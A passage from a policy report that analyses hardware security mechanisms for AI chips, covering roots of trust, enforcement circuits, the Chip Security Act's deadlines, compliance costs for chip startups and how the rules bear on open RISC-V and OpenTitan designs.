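During provisioning, the chip creates an identity key from its seed and requests a certificate. Another secret in the circuit lets the vendor confirm that the request came from a real chip. The vendor still has to stop people at the factory from leaking seeds, putting the same seed into several chips, or signing certificates for chips that don't exist. CHIPS Alliance recommends policies against all three but leaves the vendor to write and enforce them at every site where it provisions chips.

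Caliptra's designers also exclude attacks that involve removing the chip's package. That is reasonable for a cloud company protecting its own servers, but a regulator worried about smugglers would need more protection than the standard block offers.

### Why enforcement circuits are harder to reuse

A root of trust can sit in a corner of almost any chip because it communicates with the rest through a few standard connections, but an enforcement circuit has to be placed where the computing happens, a location that differs by architecture.

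If developed for a GPU, Petrie's small locks would stop the chip by locking the shared switches through which its many similar compute units exchange data. A wafer-scale chip, which Cerebras makes from most of a silicon wafer, has hundreds of thousands of small cores, each with its own memory and links to its neighbours, so it has no central switch to lock. Some cores on any wafer are faulty, so Cerebras builds the chip to route data around them, and it might also route around a few locked cores. The vendor would therefore need locks in a large share of the cores, or at the edges where data enters.

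Locks that check for a licence pose a timing problem for dataflow chips, which pass data through a chain of units set up in advance. On some related designs, such as Groq's, software fixes the clock cycle on which each value will arrive, so pausing one path for the check could put the rest of the calculation out of step. Engineers would have to include the check in the schedule or pause the whole chip at once.

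Chips also differ in how their use can be measured. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists quantities that could be metered, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. A meter on external memory would miss most of the work on a chip that keeps its data on the wafer. All these accelerators have clock cycles to count, but one cycle on a wafer-scale chip does far more work than one on a small accelerator, so the regulator would need a conversion rate for each product.

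O'Gara and colleagues warn against fitting mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are designing their own. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that circuits spread deep inside an accelerator are harder for an attacker to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit and for engineers to move to another type of chip. A guarantee processor in its own block would be easier to move, although engineers would still have to redesign its connections to the data.

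*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to secure their hardware adequately. Assuming 20 engineers worked on it throughout, the job would take 360–960 engineer-months and cost roughly $9–$24 million. Under a universal mandate, vendors would have to repeat part of that work for each architecture.

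### Published lead times and the legal deadlines

| What has to happen | Published estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Roll out location checks in firmware | As little as 6 months | IAPS, reported by Transformer |
| Change all leading accelerator designs | 1–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Secure the hardware against tampering | 18 months–4 years | CNAS |
| Replace older chips in frontier AI development | 2.7–3.9 years after launch | Petrie and Aarne, using Epoch AI's data |

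These estimates cover different work. CNAS considered leading firms whose chips already had many of the necessary features, and regarded tamper protection as the main difficulty. Ansari cites the same range for fully implementing on-chip metering, followed by four more years for the chips to become widespread enough. A startup with no security hardware could take longer. Petrie and Aarne call their estimate of 1–4 years rough, and note that Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules.

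The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a first mechanism within a year of enactment. That is enough time for a firmware update but not for a new chip. The June House amendment allows Commerce until day 270 to publish its draft rule. If Commerce took that long, a vendor that waited for the draft would have only 95 days left. A vendor that needed six months for firmware work would have to start around day 180, a month before Commerce's first report was due.

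Rehman thinks a year is far too long, given how quickly AI is advancing. That complaint is fair for inspections and firmware, provided Commerce settles the details early, but it is harder to defend for new chip designs. Commerce would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If a chip takes three years from architecture to launch, vendors would have to start designing before Commerce decided, or change chips already in development.

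The enhanced requirement would also apply when a vendor exports a chip, regardless of when it was designed, so it could cover unsold stock and older designs still in production. A rule limited to designs begun after publication would cost vendors far less, but they could keep selling older chips without the mechanism for years.

### One chip, two publication dates

In this example, a chip normally takes 36 months from the first architectural decisions to launch. Tape-out is in month 24. The first chips come back in month 29, and engineers spend the remaining seven months testing them and preparing for volume production. The next table compares a root-of-trust rule published in month 0 with one published in month 23. Apart from the three-year total, the durations are assumptions.

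| Step | Rule published in month 0 | Rule published in month 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a block | 0–3 | 23–25 |
| Connect and verify it | 3–20 | 25–32 |
| Lay out the chip, ending in tape-out | 16–24 | 30–34 |
| Write and test firmware | 6–29 | 25–39 |
| Prepare the factory to install keys | 18–29 | 29–39 |
| Build the attestation service | 20–36 | 30–43 |
| Manufacture the first compliant chips | 24–29 | 34–39 |
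| Test them and launch | 29–36 | 39–43 or 39–46 |

Under the early rule, the extra work runs alongside the accelerator's development and doesn't delay the launch. Engineers have to choose, connect and verify the block before tape-out. They can work on firmware, provisioning and the attestation service in parallel, because most of the code can be tested on an FPGA before any chips exist. But if the factory isn't ready to install keys in month 29, finished chips will sit in storage.

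Under the late rule, the vendor can delay the design to add the root of trust, which moves tape-out to month 34 and launch to month 46. Or it can send the original design to the factory on time, use those chips to find faults in the main circuits, and then tape out a revised version in month 34. If the earlier testing shortens the final stage from seven months to four, the vendor launches in month 43.

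The faster route requires a second set of masks. A small wiring fix can reuse most of the existing masks, but a new block adds transistors, so the vendor has to replace nearly the whole set. The estimate below assumes that the new set costs $20 million, that each chip sold earns $5,000 in profit, that the chip would have sold steadily for 25 months before rivals overtook it, and that the vendor never recovers the sales from the missed months.

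| | Vendor planning to sell 5,000 | Vendor planning to sell 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost per month of delay | $1 million | $200 million |
| Hold the design back (10 months late) | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Tape out twice (7 months late) | $27 million | $1.42 billion |
| Cost per chip sold, holding back | $3,333 | $3,333 |
| Cost per chip sold, taping out twice | $7,500 | $1,972 |

The small vendor should wait, because a second mask set would cost it $20 million and save only $3 million in profit. The large vendor should pay for the masks, because they would save it $600 million. Even this cheaper option adds almost 10% to a $20,000 chip, compared with 17% for the small vendor. The delay costs are probably overestimated for a large company if it can keep selling its previous chip in the meantime, or if the rule delays its rivals equally.

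Certification can delay the launch, because a laboratory needs finished chips for physical tests and even a simple FIPS module takes seven to eleven months to certify. If the vendor can't sell without a certificate, it launches in months 36–40 under the early rule and months 46–50 under the late rule. Spending $20 million on the second mask set would not make the late-rule launch any sooner. Interim approval, or a block that the vendor has already certified in another chip, would remove most of the wait for certification.

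A vendor whose design is close to tape-out when the regulator publishes the rule might also put the root of trust on the accelerator's circuit board instead of in the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a part already on the board, such as the network controller or the management controller. The vendor would avoid new masks for the accelerator and much of the delay. However, an attacker could more easily separate the root of trust from the accelerator, and the vendor would have to protect the boards until the part was fitted. The regulator could accept this arrangement for these late designs and require the on-chip version in the next generation.

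Enforcement hardware would take longer, because the vendor has to develop the mechanism before it can lay out the chip. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and layout begins 20 months before launch in this example. The chip would therefore launch 38–68 months after the rule is published, even if the vendor starts work that day.

### Signs that a schedule is slipping

The vendor has to decide before layout how many fuses the chip needs, including spares for replacing a compromised key and for recording the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. That record stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware with a known flaw. Nobody can reset a fuse, so the number of spares limits how often the vendor can raise the minimum version. If engineers are still adding fuses a few weeks before tape-out, the date will probably slip, or the chip will run out of spares while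 customers are still using it.

Some fuse problems appear only after manufacture. Of the roughly 70 requirements in the specification, CHIPS Alliance marks five for testing on finished silicon, and all five concern fuses.

Failed entropy tests also tend to appear when the first chips come back. Caliptra's start-up code counts the ones in each batch of 2,048 random bits, and its default upper limit is 1,536. A noise source that produced ones three-quarters of the time would fail about half its batches, and the chip could stall during start-up. Yet if the bits were independent, each batch would still hold about 850 bits of randomness, more than twice what the chip needs for its 384-bit seed. CHIPS Alliance therefore strongly recommends measuring the source on real chips and setting the limits to match. Changing the limits is cheap, but a source that really is too weak needs a new circuit and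 new masks.

An open debug port is more dangerous because the chip works normally with it. An owner might use the port to read the chip's secret and copy its identity to another machine. If the factory forgot to burn the fuse that closes the port, the vendor can correct the process for later chips. If the fault is in the wiring, the vendor has to change the masks and may be unable to repair chips already sold. The vendor should take chips from the production line, configured as customers will receive them, and try every command that reads fuses or opens debug access. A regulator could buy a few chips and run the same test.

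## The burden on small chip startups

If a mandate to add a root of trust costs each vendor $5 million, that is about 0.03% of the price of each chip for a company that sells a million chips, and nearly 7% for one that sells 5,000. The best-known AI chip startups could pay $5 million out of a single funding round. Companies that have raised only tens of millions of dollars would struggle, and better-funded ones might too if the mandate delayed their first product.

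### Adding up the cost for two vendors

Certification costs about $725,000 per design over five years, and design work, upkeep and outside services cost another $3.6–$7.1 million. A vendor with no root of trust would therefore pay about $4.3–$7.8 million per design, and $5 million is a round figure towards the lower end. Each chip also needs about $1.50 of silicon and perhaps $3 of secure programming, which together round up to $5.

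| | Large vendor | Small vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Price per chip | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Added unit cost | $5 | $5 |
| One-time cost per chip | $5 | $1,000 |
| **Burden per chip, without delay** | **$10 (0.03%)** | **$1,005 (6.7%)** |

The large vendor's price is realistic. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, and newer chips tend to cost more. The small vendor's price is a guess, based on the assumption that a newcomer has to undercut the market leader.

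The small vendor's cost depends heavily on the level of the mandate. With a shared network of location servers, a software-level mandate would cost it $312–$362 per chip, a little over 2% of the chip's price. CNAS's development times imply that enforcement hardware would cost $9–$24 million to develop. That is $1,800–$4,800 per chip for the small vendor, or 12–32% of the price, and $9–$24 per chip for the large vendor.

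Measuring the mandate's cost as a share of the selling price can also understate the burden. Cerebras, which makes wafer-scale chips, had a gross margin of 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). At that margin, the small vendor would have $3,000 left from each sale after production costs, and the mandate would cost a third of that.

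### What the startups of late 2026 could afford

Startups seldom publish how many chips they sell, but dividing the one-time cost by a design's total revenue gives the same percentage as dividing the cost per chip by the chip's price ($5 million ÷ $75 million = 6.7%). Revenue is also the fairer measure for Cerebras, because each of its chips does the work of many ordinary ones.

Cerebras, now a listed company, expects $940–$960 million in core revenue (an adjusted figure) for 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026*, 2026). The $5 million would be about 0.5% of that revenue. Cerebras's shares rose 17% in November on growing chip revenue and a deal with Microsoft (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026).

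About two-thirds of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue came from cloud and other services, and only $69 million came from hardware. If the company had to recover the $5 million from hardware sales alone, it would need about 1.8% of a year's hardware sales at the third-quarter rate. A law that applied only when a vendor sold a chip would miss the chips that Cerebras keeps and rents out.

Etched, which builds racks of chips for running trained models, has customer contracts worth more than $1 billion, so $5 million would be less than 0.5% of their value. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) also reports that the company shipped its first rack in July, to the trading firm Jane Street.

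Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion in October at a valuation of $6.2 billion, and says it will spend the money on volume manufacturing and expansion abroad (Tenstorrent, 2026). The $5 million would be 0.3% of the round, and the company might need to spend it only once for several products. "We built one architecture and sell it at every size," its chief executive, Jim Keller, says in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks* (Dina, 2026). A vendor with a separate architecture for each market would have to repeat more of the work.

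Two other inference chip makers raised similar sums. SambaNova raised $1 billion in July (Deutscher (2026), *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*), and Positron raised $875 million in September (Deutscher (2026), *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*). The one-time cost would be 0.5–0.6% of what each company raised.

A $5 million bill would take a larger share of the funding of firms that raise less. It would take 12% of the $43 million that TYLsemi, a designer of custom AI chips, had when it launched in July (Wheatley, 2026, *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*). It would take 14% of the $35 million round that Oxmiq closed the same month. However, Oxmiq licenses its GPU design instead of selling chips (Dina, 2026, *Raja Koduri's Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*),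 so the duty might fall on its customers.

Suppose the small vendor in the example spent $100 million designing its chip, a modest assumption for an advanced process. Even without a mandate, its $75 million in sales wouldn't cover the design, let alone production. The vendor would depend on investors' money until a second chip sold better, so the 6.7% describes a first product rather than a lasting business. The mandate would add 5% to the development budget those investors fund.

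### The cost of a six-month delay

A startup with one product must keep paying its staff while it waits to sell it. If TYLsemi's $43 million had to last two years, the company could spend about $1.8 million a month. At that rate, a six-month delay would cost $10.8 million, a quarter of the $43 million. Spread over 5,000 chips, the delay adds $2,160 per chip and raises the small vendor's burden from $1,005 to $3,165 per chip, or 21% of the chip's price.

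The delay costs more than 50 times as much as the outside fees for certification, which come to about $200,000. Even a two-week delay costs more than the vendor would spend on certification in five years, including staff time. A startup would therefore save money by paying a laboratory double to finish a month earlier.

In the earlier example, the cost of delay was instead lost sales, at $1 million a month for a vendor with 5,000 chips. That applies when rivals will overtake the chip on a fixed date. If customers will wait, the vendor keeps the profit but pays six more months of salaries. An estimate should include only the cost that applies to the vendor, because adding the two would count the same delay twice.

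Sales lost to a delay cost small and large vendors the same amount per chip, unlike one-time costs, which a small vendor spreads over fewer chips. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a six-month delay costs $1,200 per planned chip, whether the vendor planned to sell 5,000 or a million. But a startup often has no previous chip to sell during the delay.

Cerebras had operating expenses of $266.2 million in the third quarter of 2026 and recorded $155.1 million of stock-based pay, which uses no cash. If all of that pay was in operating expenses, the company spent about $37 million a month in cash, or $222 million over six months. That is an upper limit on the cost of delaying one chip by six months, because Cerebras could keep selling its existing systems and cloud services in the meantime.

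Startups that have signed customers but not yet shipped to them have the most to lose. According to *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026), Etched had $1 billion in signed sales contracts by the end of June, before it had delivered a rack. d-Matrix doesn't expect to ship its next chip, Raptor, until the last quarter of 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia Is Funding the Chip Startup Built to Beat It* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia plans to invest in d-Matrix at a valuation near $5 billion, up from $2 billion in November 2025. Even with a high valuation, a young chip company can run short of cash. MatX, another startup, may join a venture with the investment firm Coatue to get around such constraints, according to The Information's *Coatue, MatX in Talks on New Multibillion Chip-Financing Venture*.

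### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for the small vendor. The upper figure for chips sold, 25,000, comes from Etched's $1 billion in contracts, assuming half of that money pays for chips at $20,000 each.

| Input | Range | Burden per chip | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added unit cost | $2 to $40 | $1,002 to $1,040 | 6.7% to 6.9% |
| Price per chip | $30,000 to $10,000 | $1,005 | 3.4% to 10% |
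| One-time cost | $4.3 million to $7.8 million | $865 to $1,565 | 5.8% to 10.4% |
| Delay | None to six months | $1,005 to $3,165 | 6.7% to 21% |
| Chips sold | 25,000 to 1,000 | $205 to $5,005 | 1.4% to 33% |

The burden on a startup depends most on its sales volume, which is also the factor it knows least about when it designs the chip. Delay is the second most important factor. The cost of the silicon hardly matters, so a regulator can learn almost nothing about the effect on small firms from arguments about die area.

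### Compliance cost and firm size under other rules

The US Defense Department has estimated what a security rule would cost firms of different sizes. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme makes contractors show that they protect government information on their computers. According to the proposed rule's figures, reported by the defence news site DefenseScoop, a self-assessment at Level 1, the lowest, would cost a small firm nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000. At Level 2, it would cost a small firm over $37,000 and a larger one nearly $49,000.

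The larger firm is forecast to pay less than the small one at Level 1 and only about a third more at Level 2. If the larger firm had 100 times the revenue, the small firm would spend about 75 times as large a share of its revenue on the Level 2 assessment. These forecasts cover the assessment and a formal affirmation, but not the security measures themselves.

As with contractors, proving compliance would cost a small chip firm nearly as much as a large one. Small firms' disadvantage is probably greater in chips. A contractor with 20 employees has some lower costs because its network is smaller to assess than that of one with 20,000, but a chip startup's root of trust needs the same circuits, tests and factory procedures as Nvidia's.

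The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, offers evidence on how buyers react to regulation. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. A week afterwards, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Because the study followed the same websites across a fixed date, slow industry trends are unlikely to explain the change.

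A data centre worried about its own legal position might likewise prefer an accelerator from a company with a large compliance department. But the comparison is loose, because the GDPR could make a website responsible for its suppliers' conduct, whereas a chip mandate would bind the vendor. Websites can also replace a supplier quickly, while data centres choose accelerators long in advance. The GDPR's overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers. A chip startup that lost a year of orders might not survive to benefit from a similar recovery.

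### What customers would demand anyway

All these figures are based on the assumption that the mandate is the only reason to build a root of trust, but many startups have other reasons. Two of Caliptra's founders, Microsoft and Google, run large clouds, and the existence of OCP S.A.F.E. implies that large customers were already asking for firmware audits. Cerebras has just signed a deal with Microsoft, and secure boot and attestation probably came up in the negotiations.

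An estimate should therefore subtract whatever the vendor would have spent without the law. If $3.5 million of the $5 million buys features that a cloud customer would insist on, the mandate adds $1.5 million, or $300 per chip for the small vendor. That is 2% of the chip's price instead of 6.7%. The split is invented, but a vendor could estimate its own from the security requirements in its sales contracts.

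Security can also help sell a product. Burga points to a 2016 US export rule that exempted sensitive data from normal restrictions if companies encrypted it to a set standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer storage that meets the standard, and some advertise this.

The argument is weaker for vendors that don't sell to clouds. Customers buying an accelerator for a camera are unlikely to ask for attestation, and a company that rents out its own chips can decide how much protection they need. Customers are also more flexible than a statute. A buyer that badly wants a fast chip may accept the first thousand with a promise of better security in the next version. Customers are also unlikely to ask for protection against themselves, which may be the most expensive part.

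### Ways to lighten the load, and their price

The working for the next table assumes 50 small vendors, each selling 2,500 chips a year. The last three rows assume no delay.

| Measure | Small vendor's burden per chip | Price of the measure | Still universal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a six-month delay | $3,165 | None | Yes |
| Performance threshold | $0 below it, unchanged above | Slower chips have no mechanism | No |
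| Volume threshold | $0 below it | Up to 125,000 chips a year without the mechanism | No |
| Three extra years to comply | $1,005 | Up to 375,000 chips in all without the mechanism | Yes, after three years |
| Shared certified block | $665 | Dependence on a few suppliers | Yes |
| Public funding above 2% of price | $300 | $176 million | Yes |
| Self-declaration | $920 | Weaker evidence | Yes |

Performance thresholds would spare the makers of camera and car chips, for whom a mandate makes least sense. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and they argue that governance should target the few developers who use these chips in large numbers, not startups and academics. But a threshold would not help a startup that sets out to build a very fast chip.

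Volume thresholds would help that startup. To keep a $5 million cost below 5% of revenue, the law would have to exempt designs with lifetime sales under $100 million ($5 million ÷ 0.05). A 2% limit would raise the exemption to $250 million. The 125,000 chips pose less risk to the regulator than their number implies, because frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 chips and one exempt vendor would need 40 years to supply that many. Combining chips from 50 vendors into one training cluster would be very difficult. The exemption is riskier if the regulator wants to control the running of finished models, which takes far fewer chips.

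A threshold based on the number of chips would favour Cerebras, because its chips are enormous. The draft rule in Burga's proposal avoids this by counting total processing performance. His proposal also shows how smugglers can get round a per-company limit by setting up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars. A vendor threshold should therefore count all sales of a chip design together, whichever company sells it.

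Timing is a harder problem. Nobody can add a root of trust to finished silicon, so a startup that sold more chips than it expected would have to stop selling at the threshold or break the law. The obvious remedy is to apply the requirement to the company's next design.

**Phase-in periods** remove the most expensive part of the burden while still making the mandate universal in the end. The Defense Department chose a three-year rollout for CMMC to limit the financial impact, especially on small firms, according to Friedman (2025) in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* gives the number of small entities expected to have to comply: 1,104 in the first year, 5,565 in the second, 18,554 in the third and 229,818 from the fourth. Only 8% of the eventual total would have to comply by the third year, which gives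 assessors time to build capacity but leaves a large increase in the fourth.

The delay before a requirement takes effect has to match the product. Burga suggests 60 days for location checks and 10 months for mechanisms that slow a chip down. Those periods would suit a vendor whose chips already have the necessary hardware, but a startup that needs new silicon would want a full design cycle of about three years.

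**A shared certified block** would save the small vendor most of its certification costs, or about $600,000. If the supplier also ran the attestation service and did half the firmware work and patching, the vendor would save roughly another $1.6 million. After an assumed $500,000 in fees to the supplier, the vendor's one-time cost would fall from $5 million to $3.3 million. The regulator would have to approve a mechanism once and then accept it in other chips, much as Burga proposes to fast-track chips whose security mechanisms the government has already approved.

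Companies like Oxmiq could go further and include the block in the GPU designs they license. The supplier might also be a competitor, such as Nvidia. d-Matrix is fitting Raptor into Nvidia's server racks through NVLink Fusion, a connection that Nvidia opened to other chipmakers in 2025. If those racks came with much of the attestation system, using them would be cheaper for a startup than building its own. The law would then make some vendors more dependent on Nvidia, the largest, even though it was meant to bind them all equally.

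Public funding could cover a vendor's compliance costs above a chosen limit. If the limit were 2% of a $15,000 chip's price, the small vendor would pay $300 per chip and the government would pay $705, or about $3.5 million over 5,000 chips. For 50 such vendors, the government would pay $176 million, nearly 15 times what CBO expects the Chip Security Act to cost it. Funding one good shared block would be much cheaper. Grants should also depend on a company's resources, since few taxpayers would want to subsidise Etched, which is valued at $21 billion. Funding wouldn't help a vendor that learned of the rule a month before tape-out.

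Self-declaration saves little. CMMC uses it at Level 1, where contractors assess themselves against 15 controls and certify the result, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). For a chip vendor, it would remove about $425,000 in laboratory, consulting and government charges, or $85 per chip. The engineering would cost as much as before, unless the vendor falsely certified that it had done the work.

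Burga would rather reward vendors for adding security than universally require mechanisms that still need years of research, because such a requirement could force vendors to install features that aren't commercially viable. His proposal would let a company in a less trusted country import 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence if the chips had certified security, but only 200 if they didn't. He designed it around a January 2025 export rule that the Commerce Department said that May it would not enforce, so the numbers are now only illustrative.

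At $3,000 gross profit per chip, the small vendor would need to sell about 1,670 more chips to recover $5 million, slightly more than one foreign customer's additional allowance for a year. A startup with several such customers would install the mechanism willingly, but one that sold only to American buyers would gain nothing from it and could keep selling chips without it.

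## The burden on open RISC-V designs

Many small chip companies use RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use in a processor without paying a licence fee. A universal mandate wouldn't prevent that, but it could conflict with some owners' wish to replace a chip's firmware with their own. It could also cost a university more than $100,000 per test chip unless the law made an exception.

### Four meanings of "open"

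An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor understands. The RISC-V list is public, but a company can keep secret how its processor carries them out, and the list doesn't determine whether the chip checks its firmware. Nvidia's GPUs, which reportedly contain 10–40 RISC-V cores each, are closed designs. Petrie and Aarne say that some of those cores power a system processor with access to everything in the GPU. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, also runs on RISC-V cores, and Tenstorrent's Blackhole accelerator has 768 of them, according to RISC-V International, the body that maintains the standard.

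"Open" can also mean that a designer has published the RTL, so anyone can inspect the chip's logic, change it or have it manufactured. It can mean that the firmware's source code is public, or that owners may change the firmware on chips they have bought. A vendor can offer one kind of openness without another, for example by publishing its firmware but building a chip that runs only copies the vendor has signed.

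| What is open | Software-level mandate | Root-of-trust mandate | Enforcement-hardware mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| RTL | No effect if the chip can already sign | Needs a protected block, which can be open too | Needs limiting circuits, which anyone with the RTL could delete before manufacture |
| Firmware source | Can stay public | Can stay public | Can stay public |
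| Owner's freedom to change firmware | Remains, if the firmware can't read the key | Remains, if the chip reports the change | Lost for firmware that enforces the limit |

Attestation would show home-made firmware as an unfamiliar fingerprint but wouldn't stop it from running. The owner would lose the freedom to install it only if the regulator rejected all unapproved fingerprints. If firmware enforces a licence, however, an owner who can rewrite the firmware can remove the licence check. Petrie's small locks avoid this problem because they are fixed circuits with no firmware.

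Even designs with open RTL usually have closed parts. On his blog bunniestudios, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang describes advising Cramium, a startup developing a security chip on a 22 nm process. The company planned to publish the logic that mattered most for security, but its factory's confidentiality terms covered the physical layout. Huang wrote that the open programme backed by Google and eFabless supported only much older 90–180 nm processes at the time. Open-hardware teams therefore already work with some secrets, so a requirement to hide a key in an otherwise public design would not be a new kind of compromise for them.

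### Who answers for a changed design

Suppose a university publishes the RTL for an accelerator, and a company modifies it, orders 5,000 chips from a factory and sells them. The June House amendment to the Chip Security Act places the duty on the designer, but the university and the company both designed this chip. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, applies to a "product" that someone exports, re-exports or transfers. This suggests that the company is responsible, because the university has only published code.

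The company is also the only one of the two that could comply. The university can't install keys because it has no access to the factory, and it has no list of customers to send patches to and no sales to pay for either. Holding it responsible would discourage it from publishing without making the company's chips any safer. (EU product law draws a similar line between publishing open-source code and selling a product that contains it.)

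A rule based on sales would still miss chips that organisations order for their own use. A cloud company could take the published RTL and order 50,000 chips for its own data centres, or ten laboratories could share an order. A better rule would bind whoever orders the chips from the factory. That organisation would also be responsible for deleting any mechanism that the original design included.

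### Whether a certificate survives a change

Caliptra's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and use the code, but CHIPS Alliance says the RTL and firmware are "intended to be adopted as-is, without modification". A vendor that changes the code can no longer assume that other companies' tests and reviews apply to its version.

Even unmodified copies of Caliptra can differ, because CHIPS Alliance numbers versions of the RTL, the permanent boot code and the updatable firmware separately. It lists six compatible combinations for Caliptra 1.0 to 1.2. Since a FIPS certificate applies to an exact version, a certificate for one combination would not automatically cover the other five.

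A vendor that leaves a certified block unchanged could move it to another chip for NIST's $2,500 fee plus the laboratory's charges. A vendor that rewrites the encryption circuits would probably need a new certificate, which would cost roughly $200,000 in outside fees, or $40 per chip if it sold 5,000. The certificate doesn't cover the rest of the accelerator, so a root-of-trust mandate would leave both vendors free to modify most of an open design.

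Enforcement circuits would restrict modification much more. If thousands of locks sit among the computing circuits, almost any change to those circuits changes what surrounds a lock. Someone would then have to confirm that the locks still stop the chip, even if nobody had edited the locks. Each modified version of an open design might need that test, and the companies that make these versions are often small.

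### OpenTitan

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust from Google and its partners, shows how long such a project can take. According to the project's history, OpenTitan began in 2018. Its engineers froze the RTL code for the first chip, Earl Grey, in June 2023 and sent the design to the factory that November. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton started production in February 2025, and the chip reached buyers in Chromebooks in March 2026. Getting from frozen code to a product on sale took 33 months, even though the code was free and Google paid for much of the work.

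Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that the project has more than 275 contributors and runs over 40,000 tests each night. Google was preparing to use the chip in its data centres later that year. The project's other backers include lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the code. lowRISC (2026) announced in June that the chipmaker Realtek had joined.

Earl Grey is a separate chip, so an accelerator vendor would put it on the circuit board. A second design, Darjeeling, goes inside a larger chip. Rivos, a startup that develops RISC-V processors for AI servers, announced in October 2025 that it had installed keys in a root of trust based on Darjeeling. No law required Rivos to do this, but it is close to what a universal mandate would require of a small vendor.

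Certification has taken longer than production. Antmicro (2026), whose software simulates the Nuvoton chip, said in September 2026 that the chip was "targeting" FIPS 140-3 Level 1 overall, with Level 3 for physical security, and a Common Criteria certificate. No certificate appears to name OpenTitan yet, though one could be listed under Nuvoton's product name. If the law had required a certificate before sale, the chip would apparently have reached customers at least six months later than it did.

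Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has independently tested the chip. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes opening the chip's package, disturbing its circuits with lasers and looking for secrets leaking through physical signals. The work led to several hardening measures, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The institute's laboratory holds a Common Criteria site certificate at the highest assurance level, but that certificate does not cover the chip.

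A small vendor can use the OpenTitan code for free, but some of the support costs money. lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026) explains that integration guides, checklists and documents for Common Criteria certification are for paying members. Only top-tier members are promised notice of security problems before engineers have fixed them. Academic and non-profit groups can join for free, on terms they negotiate. A regulator that relied on OpenTitan could pay to make the certification documents public, which would probably cost far less than having every startup write its own.

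### Who signs the firmware

Caliptra and OpenTitan both publish their firmware, but they give owners different amounts of control. Both the vendor and the owner must sign Caliptra's firmware, so the owner can refuse an update but can't install a modified version without the vendor's approval. SemiAnalysis quotes one of the project's engineers as saying the firmware has to be open source, partly to stop companies from adding features that weaken its security.

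OpenTitan gives the owner more control. The chip's maker signs the first stages of the boot process, and the last of them checks the next stage against the owner's keys. After that, the owner can run any code it signs. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* sets out what happens when someone sells the chip:

1. The current owner erases its secrets and signs a command that unlocks the chip.
2. The buyer sends over its public keys, and the seller or the maker signs them.
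3. The chip checks that signature, generates a new secret for the buyer and stores the buyer's keys.
4. Once the buyer's code has started successfully, the chip disables the seller's keys.

After the transfer, the chip has a new owner identity for attestation. To track chips through resale, a regulator would need an identity that stays the same. Caliptra has one in the permanent certificate that the vendor issues during manufacture, and owners can add a renewable identity on top of it.

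The maker can't unlock an OpenTitan chip that somebody else owns, so a licence check in the owner's part of the firmware would be useless against a smuggler, who could replace it. But a vendor could put the check in the last stage that the maker signs. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that only the maker can update this stage after manufacture. The owner would keep control of everything that runs afterwards, as long as that later code couldn't switch off the circuit that enforces the licence. OpenTitan also has a mode that fixes the owner permanently at the factory, which is simpler for the vendor but removes much more of the buyer's freedom.

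Signing authority can be divided further. IBM describes servers in which the owner signs other parties' keys, and those parties then sign the firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that their guarantee processor accept an update only if a minimum number of named parties approve it. Those parties could include the vendor, the owner and one or more governments. A rule that let any one party veto updates would need an emergency route, because that party could block an urgent security fix.

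Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), a company that sells a consumer product must give buyers the information they need, including any keys, to install modified versions of the covered software. The rule doesn't apply if nobody, including the vendor, can install a modified version, as with code in permanent memory. It also doesn't cover equipment that only businesses use, so it would exclude most data-centre accelerators but might include a card for home computers. The vendor of such a card couldn't release an updatable licence check under GPLv3 and also prevent buyers from removing it. The vendor could instead release the check under Apache 2.0, which has no such requirement. That would be easy if the check were a small separate program, but much harder if it had to be part of a large body of code that other people had written.

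### What Tenstorrent documents

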